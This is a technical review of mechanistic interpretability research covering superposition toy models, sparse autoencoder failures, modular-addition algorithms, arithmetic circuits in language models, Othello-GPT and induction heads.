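In the toy model, a feature is a single number stored along a single direction. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle. When they moved an activation to a different point on the circle, the model's answers changed accordingly on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, which have to be read together. A sparse autoencoder could give each day its own latent, but a list of seven latents would not show that Sunday is next to Monday. Shi and colleagues also mention quantities that vary along curved surfaces, and stress that such examples limit how widely the assumption of one direction per feature applies but do not show how common the exceptions are.

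The toy model's basic version also assumes that features are independent, and it arranges them in small, separate polygons. Language models represent related concepts in related directions, which form clusters and other patterns unlike those polygons. This mismatch may be easier to fix. According to Shi and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues (2026) gave toy models correlated features and found that related features could help reconstruct one another instead of only interfering. With few dimensions or with weight decay, the models formed clusters and circles similar to those in language models. If so, the mismatch came from assuming independent features, not from assuming superposition.

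Features are also not independent when one implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with the letter S. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found that a latent for words starting with S could fail to activate on particular S words because a latent for the individual word represented the first letter instead. They called this feature absorption.

An autoencoder's sparsity penalty encourages a latent for a general feature to stay inactive when a more specific feature implies it. Suppose "starts with S" has direction u, "short" has a perpendicular direction v, both have length 1, and the activation for "short" is u + v. An autoencoder with a latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it replaces v with a unit direction halfway between u and v, it can reconstruct u + v equally well from that latent alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.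 The latent for "starts with S" is then inactive on "short". If the features were independent, v would often occur without u, and the combined direction would then reconstruct the activation poorly.

Absorption is therefore a failure of the autoencoder, even if the language model stores both features exactly as the toy model would. It still matters a great deal in practice. A latent used to monitor for dangerous requests might fail to activate on a particular kind of dangerous request because a narrower latent has absorbed it.

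The toy model also has a fixed list of features, chosen by its designers. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or whether there is a single correct list of them. A larger sparse autoencoder may split one latent into several narrower ones, and autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different latents. Barez and colleagues list both among the method's known failures. Finding 4 million latents with a larger autoencoder, after a smaller one found a million, therefore does not show that the model has at least 4 million features.

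Some of the activation is usually left over. In the toy model h is exactly Wx, whereas Shi and colleagues write

h = Wf + ξ,

where f holds the feature values and ξ is whatever the features do not account for. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so as much as a third could remain. This is not necessarily evidence against the toy model. Some of the remainder may come from features too rare for the dictionary to have learned. Elhage and colleagues gave themselves as an example, since language models know of several of them although their names probably make up far less than one in a million tokens. But some of it may come from features that are active most of the time, or from ones that do not correspond to directions at all, and these would contradict the assumptions of sparsity and linearity.

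In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind compared linear probes trained on a model's activations with probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents, to test whether the latents were useful for detecting harmful intent in prompts. Both could do well on prompts like those in training, but the latent-based probes did worse on prompts of a different kind. If the autoencoder had isolated the concept the model uses, relying on a few latents should have helped the probe ignore accidental patterns in its training data. Partly as a result, the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

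The assumption that failed here is that the dictionary contains the relevant feature in a usable form. It is hard to tell whether the toy model or the training method is responsible. Absorption could produce the same result, and so could a concept of harmful intent that is spread over many latents. The linear probes' good performance is also compatible with superposition. Linear probes are severely limited in the two-feature example because both features are squeezed into one dimension, but in a layer with thousands of dimensions, interference with any one feature can be far smaller. Later researchers have turned to artificial data with known features to separate these explanations.

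### Superposition and the fall of loss with width

Sparse autoencoders test the toy model indirectly, because their own errors affect the results. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) instead uses a version of the toy model to predict how quickly a language model's loss falls as the model gets wider.

Their main runs had 10,240 features, some of which occurred much more often than others. The researchers controlled how many features the network stored by changing the weight decay. With strong weight decay, the network had little superposition and stored only about as many features as it had dimensions. The loss then came almost entirely from the features it didn't store, and equaled their total frequency times 4/3, the average square of an active feature's value. How fast the loss fell as the number of dimensions, m, increased depended on the data. If the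 frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^(α−1).

When the researchers instead pushed every direction towards length 1, the network stored all the features and the loss came from interference. For ν directions of length 1, the average squared overlap cannot be less than

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)),

which is close to 1/m if ν is much larger than m. With 50,000 directions, it is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. An interfering feature adds an error proportional to the overlap, and the loss squares that error, so doubling the width should roughly halve the loss. In the toy model it did, for a wide range of feature frequencies. The loss fell faster only when a few features were very much more common than the others.

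Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the matrix that produces the final scores as W. The average squared overlap between its rows fell roughly as 1/m. To the models' losses they fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, against a prediction of 1. Doubling the width would then reduce the first part to about 53% of its previous value rather than 50%. From published results on the Chinchilla models they inferred a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06.

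Agreement this close is unusual for a toy model, but it can arise in other ways. The overlaps are the weaker evidence, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. They show that the rows are spread out, but hardly distinguish a learned arrangement from a random one. The fall in loss may not come from width alone, because wider models usually have more layers too. The toy model leaves out the transformer's layers, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite an earlier toy model in which the same 1/m scaling comes from averaging noise over many parameters that do the same job, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

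The choice of tokens as features also matters. Some overlap at the output is unavoidable because the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the layer is only a few thousand numbers wide. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders are mostly interested in more abstract features in the middle of the model, and Shi and colleagues note that this analysis did not measure those layers.

Weight decay reduces superposition in the toy model. Developers usually train language models with weight decay too, yet those models still show strong superposition by Liu and colleagues' measure. They suggest that the cause may be the different loss function that language models use, but did not test this.

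*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyzes the toy model theoretically for many features and a large width, and finds a continuous transition at a critical width. Below this width, the network represents only some features, and extra width has little effect on the loss. Above it, the network represents every feature, and the loss falls as 1/m. Unequal feature frequencies delay the transition. The analysis supports the explanation of the 1/m law within the toy model. However, Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to the number of features active at once, whereas the newer paper finds that it grows roughly with the square of that number above the transition.

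### Computing with features in superposition

Language models compute with features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues also trained a toy model with 100 features and 40 neurons to output each feature's absolute value. Computing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse, the model approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. They suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neurons.

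A later study of such computation shows how a toy model can mislead. As Shi and colleagues recount, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the others, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. But the network also had a connection that bypassed its neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that because of this connection, the task included mixing the features as well as applying the ReLU. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Their curves came from single runs, and they could not fully explain the original network.

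Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without the mixing. With squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the network spread its errors over all the features. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons made the network output the second feature, so this network did appear to compute in superposition.

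In these experiments, squared error was enough to make a network share dimensions for storage but not neurons for computation. Language models are trained on neither squared nor fourth-power error, so the toy models don't show how much of this sharing to expect in language models.

Finding the result of a computation in a model's activations does not settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random layer lets a linear readout approximately recover whether any two given features are both active. A successful probe for this in a language model therefore would not show that the model had learned the computation.

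Superposition creates a related problem for researchers who trace circuits through the weights. A direction that one layer writes to may overlap slightly with a direction that a later layer reads from, so that the weights seem to connect two unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue for explaining how a model works in general rather than on a single example. They say that Anthropic focused on explanations of single examples mainly to avoid this problem, and they went back to toy models to study it.

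### Whether the toy model transfers

Production models probably do share the toy model's basic form of representation. At the output, they have far more tokens than dimensions and represent the tokens with overlapping directions. The evidence from the middle layers is less direct. Elhage and colleagues regarded neurons that respond to several unrelated things as the best support for their model, but such neurons can have other causes. Rotating a set of perpendicular features spreads each of them over several neurons without any superposition. Some networks also develop these neurons by chance, because of their random starting weights, even when they have room for every feature. Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Dictionaries with millions of meaningful latents make superposition the most plausible explanation, though they do not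 give a reliable count of features. There is much less support for the toy model's regular polygons and polyhedra in production models, as Elhage and colleagues expected.

Nobody has shown that production models also compute the way the toy model does. The original toy model only stores its input and reads it back, which language models don't have to do. Some networks do compute with shared neurons, so it is possible. But to show that a language model does this, researchers would need to trace a comparable mechanism through its weights, where interference makes tracing hardest.

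It is also unknown how far superposition explains a production model's behavior. The fit to the loss suggests that superposition may limit the whole model's performance, which would help explain how many errors the model makes but not how it arrives at any particular answer. Sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained, and even a perfect dictionary would show only what a layer represents, not what the next layer does with it.

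## Whether algorithms found in arithmetic and board-game networks appear in language models

A toy model could match how language models store features but not how they compute with them. Researchers can compare computations fairly directly in arithmetic, by training a small network to add and then examining how a language model adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the network adds by rotation around a circle.

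### Addition by rotation

Suppose the numbers from 0 to P − 1 sit at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number n then has the angle wn, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k, the frequency, determines how far apart on the circle consecutive numbers are. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Its attention layer and MLP then combine these values through products:

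cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The network now has the angle of the sum. Its last matrices give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

In addition modulo 7 with k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, the cosine and sine are (−0.223, −0.975) for 5 and (−0.901, −0.434) for 4. The first two formulas give about (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, 9. This is the position of 2, since 9 and 2 are the same point on a circle of seven numbers. So c = 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.623, and all other answers score below zero.

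With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbors are much closer. The correct answer still scores 1, but the next best scores cos(2π/113), only about 0.0015 lower. Choosing another k does not help, because 113 is prime and a different frequency only changes which numbers are neighbors. Weight decay penalizes the large weights needed to multiply all the scores by a huge factor. The network instead adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5, an answer that is off by one would score about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, would score about 2.6.

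### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

The network has 512 neurons and was trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It learned to use waves without being designed to. Nanda and colleagues found the waves with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Only six of 56 frequencies were prominent in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

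The final scores also fit the theory. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of their variance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the other components had been making predictions slightly worse. When the researchers removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines from the neurons to the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

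Few explanations of a trained network account for so much of its behavior. But explaining one small network with one task took a great deal of manual effort, and Nanda and colleagues thought researchers would need automated methods to do anything similar for larger models.

### Grokking

The network fit its training examples quickly but did badly on other sums for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Then its accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

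Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to define two progress measures, which they could calculate at any point in training to look for earlier signs of the jump. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the rotation method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how much of the network's success on those examples comes from memorization.

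For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training examples. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was gradually replacing memorized answers with ones computed by rotation, without any visible change in its accuracy. Test accuracy jumped in the third phase, which lasted until about epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining memorization. Networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularization never made this jump. With enough training data, networks generalized without a delay.

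This is a good example of what a toy model can reveal about training, since a capability that seemed to appear suddenly had been developing for thousands of epochs. The measures are less useful for warning of a jump in advance, because they depend on the five key frequencies, which the researchers identified only in the finished network, and the team could not predict when the jump would happen. The measures also may not carry over to other arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that the indicator that tracks grokking on modular addition differs from the one for modular multiplication.

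### Clock, Pizza and other solutions

Not all small networks add this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59. They called the rotation method the Clock and found a second method, the Pizza, in networks very similar to those of Nanda and colleagues.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This takes only absolute values, which a ReLU layer can compute easily. The method has a weakness, however, because two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the center, where all the lines meet. The score of an answer is therefore

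|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. On the circle of seven numbers, 5 and 4 are neighbors, and their correct answer scores 0.90. The numbers 5 and 1 are nearly opposite each other, so theirs scores only 0.22. Pizza networks cope by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. One such network had an accuracy of 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

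This network was a transformer with attention fixed at a constant value. For each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. The researchers then blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two methods. Networks were more likely to use the Clock when attention was stronger, and the Pizza when they were wider. Some networks may have combined the two.

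Most of the networks used neither method in a clean form. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% met the researchers' strict test for circular embeddings. With two, three or four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of their algorithms for future work. The results show that a network can solve an exact task in many ways, even when the task has a neat solution. The percentages don't measure how common circles are in ordinary transformers, because they come from a deliberate mixture of attention settings.

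Other researchers have sought a description that covers more of these cases. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the Clock to other operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list. The network multiplies matrices that stand for the two operations, rather than adding angles, and rotation is a special case. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for modular addition. Fourier methods also appear outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes one in a small recurrent network, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes one in a network that generates an image of the answer.

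Such unification makes the shared method more general by leaving out details. The general version may be enough to explain why all these networks get the right answer. But predicting which sums will become less accurate when a circle is damaged still requires knowing whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, because only the Pizza works poorly for numbers opposite each other on a circle.

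### Number helices in language models

Nanda's guess that none of the Fourier details would carry over to other problems was too pessimistic. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition relied on Fourier features of numbers, and they found preliminary signs of similar features in larger models.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which had special training in arithmetic. The models added numbers from 0 to 99 using ordinary addition, so 70 + 60 had to give 130. They answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the problems correctly, respectively.

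Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the language models they studied represent a number a approximately by nine values. One is proportional to a, and the others are the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A wave with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it distinguishes last digits, and a wave with period 2 distinguishes odd from even. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix because it combines circles with a straight line.

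Using several periods solves the same problem as using five frequencies in the toy network. On a circle with period 100, a number and its neighbor differ in score by only 1 − cos(3.6°), or about 0.002. The circles with periods 10, 5 and 2 add differences of 0.19, 0.69 and 2. Those three circles give 62 and 72 the same score, but the period-100 circle separates them by 0.19, and the straight line also helps separate them.

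To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations at that number with values calculated from the helix for the right one. At the most responsive layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix was less successful on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, where a general-purpose compression of the same size did better. The model's representation of numbers therefore probably has structure that the helix leaves out.

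Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the stages of addition in GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. With only 1% of the neurons active and the rest held at their averages, the model solved 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these neurons with values from fitted waves, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs.

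Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. Their evidence is stronger for its beginning and end than for its middle, where sines and cosines are multiplied. They could not isolate that multiplication, and they say that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the toy network either. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm also starts with circles and ends with the angle of the sum, so finding both does not establish which method connects them. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer than in the other two models.

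### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For each operation, they looked for the neurons that mattered most, then plotted which pairs of numbers activated each neuron.

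Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in Llama 3 8B was active on subtraction problems with answers between about 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others were active when the first number was even, or when the answer left a certain remainder after division. On 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They see it as a collection of memorized rules rather than a proper algorithm or memorization of every sum.

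A circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs retained 96% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to one of their types of rule, though an overlap of only 60% between a neuron's activity and the rule counted as a match. When they removed all the neurons matched to one type of rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. No single rule was essential, because other rules still favored the correct answer.

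The rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support on problems the model got wrong than on problems it got right, either because some neurons failed to respond when they should have or because they raised that answer's score too little. The problems it got wrong did not have fewer applicable rules.

The training history did not resemble grokking. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that its final set of rules developed gradually and explained most of its arithmetic at every stage. They saw no earlier method give way to a better one, though such a change could have happened before step 23,000, when the model was not yet good at arithmetic. Still, the toy network's three phases are a poor guide to how this model learned to add.

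In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labor in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they traced how it adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. The researchers identified these paths in a more interpretable substitute for the model, then checked them by suppressing features in the model itself. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which covered many subjects besides arithmetic.

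### Months and weekdays

Some problems given to language models involve modular arithmetic. Six months after August is February, because 8 + 6 = 14 and 14 is 2 modulo 12. Language models also represent the months in a circle, so one might expect them to rotate around that circle as the toy network does.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about months, weekdays and hours. They searched for small sets of directions in the model's activations that held the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. To check a set, they copied the values along its directions from one question into another. If the directions hold the starting month, copying their values from a question about October into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. This worked more than 95% of the time just before the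 MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, it worked much less often for the starting month, and directions for the answer had appeared. The same change occurred at layer 18 for ordinary addition.

To answer "six months after August", the model first computed 14 and then converted it to February, rather than adding modulo 12. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across the months questions, it gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never answered with the name of a month. On harder questions such as "twenty months after October", the model often found the right sum but failed to convert it to the right month.

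The circle of months is present at the word "August". But at the last token, where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model has computed the sum. For all the tasks, they found circles at layer 18 with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers.

They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that perform much of the computation. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with different periods, and the neurons in a group jointly produce a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo that period. For 18 + 4, the vectors for periods 5 and 10 both point to 2. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even.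 Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the correct answer.

Feucht and colleagues' study of Llama is perhaps the clearest test so far of whether the toy network's algorithm transfers, and the result is mixed. Llama uses circles to add, as the toy network does, but on a task that calls for modular addition it uses decimal addition and then converts the result. This is likely because Llama has to add ordinary numbers anyway and can reuse that ability for months, whereas the toy network had only one task. However, the study covered only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

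### Whether the accounts conflict

The table compares these accounts. Its percentages measure different things, so they do not rank the explanations.

| Work | Models | Proposed mechanism | Result of a main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Helices combined by a Clock-like method | In GPT-J, the fitted helix had about 86% of the effect of the real activations |
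| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Many neurons with separate rules | In Llama 3 8B, the arithmetic circuit kept 96% of performance |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Parallel paths for approximate size and last digit | Suppressing features supported the traced paths |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Decimal addition with waves of several periods | Removing 28 neurons cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24% |

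Nikankin and colleagues' 96% figure, for example, shows that they found the right components, but not that the rules they assigned to the neurons explain 96% of what those components do.

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 2 follows a simple rule, but its activity is also a wave with period 10. One of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied combines signals for starting hours that are multiples of five and for offsets such as six or eleven. It looks like an arbitrary heuristic by itself, but it helps to compute a sum on a circle together with the other neurons of period 5. The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit either description, since a rule about last digits is periodic and an estimate of size could come from a wave with a long period or a straight line.

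Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism models use. Their view is harder to dispute for arithmetic as a whole than for addition, because about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the evidence for a helix is weaker for multiplication and division. For addition, models reuse the same few neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which suggests a mechanism more general than a list of memorized cases. It is still not a perfect algorithm, since the models make mistakes.

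Feucht and colleagues may also have found part of the missing middle step. Llama's MLPs have a gate, which multiplies two signals within each neuron. On the cyclic tasks, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one signal depended mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the amount to add. The Clock needs this kind of multiplication. But on ordinary addition, both signals in every neuron depended on both numbers, so the resemblance to the Clock is incomplete.

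The results may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. All the open models above treat at least all one- and two-digit numbers as single tokens, whereas Google's Gemma 2 reads one digit at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model must take extra steps to combine the digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether Fourier structure appears. It also finds that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations function. Finding waves in a new model is therefore a reason to test for this kind of addition, but it does not establish that the model adds this way.

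The toy network led researchers to look for circles in language models and gave them useful ideas about what the circles might be for. But it was a poor guide to which circles they would find, how the models would use them on modular problems, and how the ability would develop in training.

### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. The training data contained only lists of moves from games, with no board or rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves with very few errors.

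They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on fewer than 2% of squares, while linear probes were wrong on about 20%, so the network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. When the researchers changed the activations until the probe read a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board, which showed that the network used this information.

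The apparent complexity came mostly from the labels. Li and colleagues had labeled each square as black, white or empty. In 2023, Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg instead labeled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked very well. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and describing the board from the current player's point of view lets it use the same representation for both. With the new labels, researchers could also change the network's representation of the board simply by adding a vector to its activations.

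Othello-GPT has a readable representation of the board in its activations and uses it to choose moves. In 2024, a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined how the network computes this representation and found many independent rules that each cover a small area of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it helps mark discs along that line as the opponent's. It does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Other neurons recognize particular arrangements that make a particular move legal. The group could not rule out that the network also has a more compact algorithm, but its best guess was that the network had learned only a bag of heuristics.

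Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristic rules can work reliably in a board game, but no single heuristic is likely to cover all the possible results in arithmetic. A programmer would write one procedure for Othello that searches outward from the new disc and use it on every square. A transformer has no built-in way to apply one procedure to every square, so learning the cases separately may be easier for it.

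The account of the board remains correct and useful, because it predicts what happens when someone edits the activations. But it doesn't show that the network applies the rules of Othello the same way everywhere on the board. If the network relies on local rules, it could handle an arrangement correctly in one corner and get the same arrangement wrong in another.

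## Whether two-layer models explain in-context learning in large ones

Unlike the arithmetic and Othello networks, which each learned one exact task, toy language models learn from ordinary text, as production models do, so their mechanisms might be more likely to recur in large models. The best-studied candidate is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models in 2021. Some of the same researchers later proposed that induction heads cause most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task by using earlier text or examples in its prompt, without changing its weights.

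### How an induction circuit works

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches another "Mrs". A model with an induction circuit will give more probability to "Dursley" as the next token (treating the name as a single token). The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, the kind that Trott tracked across the Pythia models. At "Dursley", it attends to the token before and adds a signal to the residual stream indicating that this token was "Mrs". The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "Mrs", it compares "Mrs" with the signals at all earlier positions. The signal at "Dursley" matches, so the head attends there, copies "Dursley" and raises its score.

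The circuit works for any two tokens, even in a sequence of random tokens that no model could have memorized.

A single attention layer cannot do this in the same way. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query vector computed at the current position with a key vector computed at each earlier position. In the first layer, the stream at "Dursley" contains only the embedding of "Dursley", so the key there cannot show that "Mrs" came before it. A head could match the second "Mrs" with the first, but it would then copy "Mrs". It could also learn during training that "Dursley" often follows "Mrs", and copy the name if it has appeared earlier, but that would not help with two tokens that never appeared together in training.

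### The phase change in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, investigated whether these circuits account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They measured it as

in-context learning = loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token,

averaged over many texts. A model that makes good use of earlier text should predict the 500th token better than the 50th. They studied 34 transformers at Anthropic. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

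In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before this "phase change", the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats, which means the model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models never formed induction heads or developed much in-context learning.

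The models' predictions also changed as one would expect. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together need not cause each other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

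k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. The key at "Dursley" can now include information about "Mrs", so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. In small models, then, being able to match on the previous token is enough to produce the jump.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing these heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but the size of the reduction is harder to interpret because some of the learning may come from attention layers and MLPs working together.

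### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. They had evidence from only about 15 snapshots of each model's training that the same changes occurred together, and some striking examples of what individual heads do.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the paper's definition of an induction head on random tokens also helped with translation. When the model read a sentence in English and then in French, the head attended to the English word that should be translated next. Another head handled made-up lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. This head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, compared with about a quarter for a head that ignored the types. These heads seem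 to match on similar meaning rather than identical tokens, which makes it more plausible that induction could support general learning from a prompt. But a few examples cannot show how much of that learning it supports.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational for large models. The paper also suggests that the phase change might instead be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. That would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that only large models have room for.

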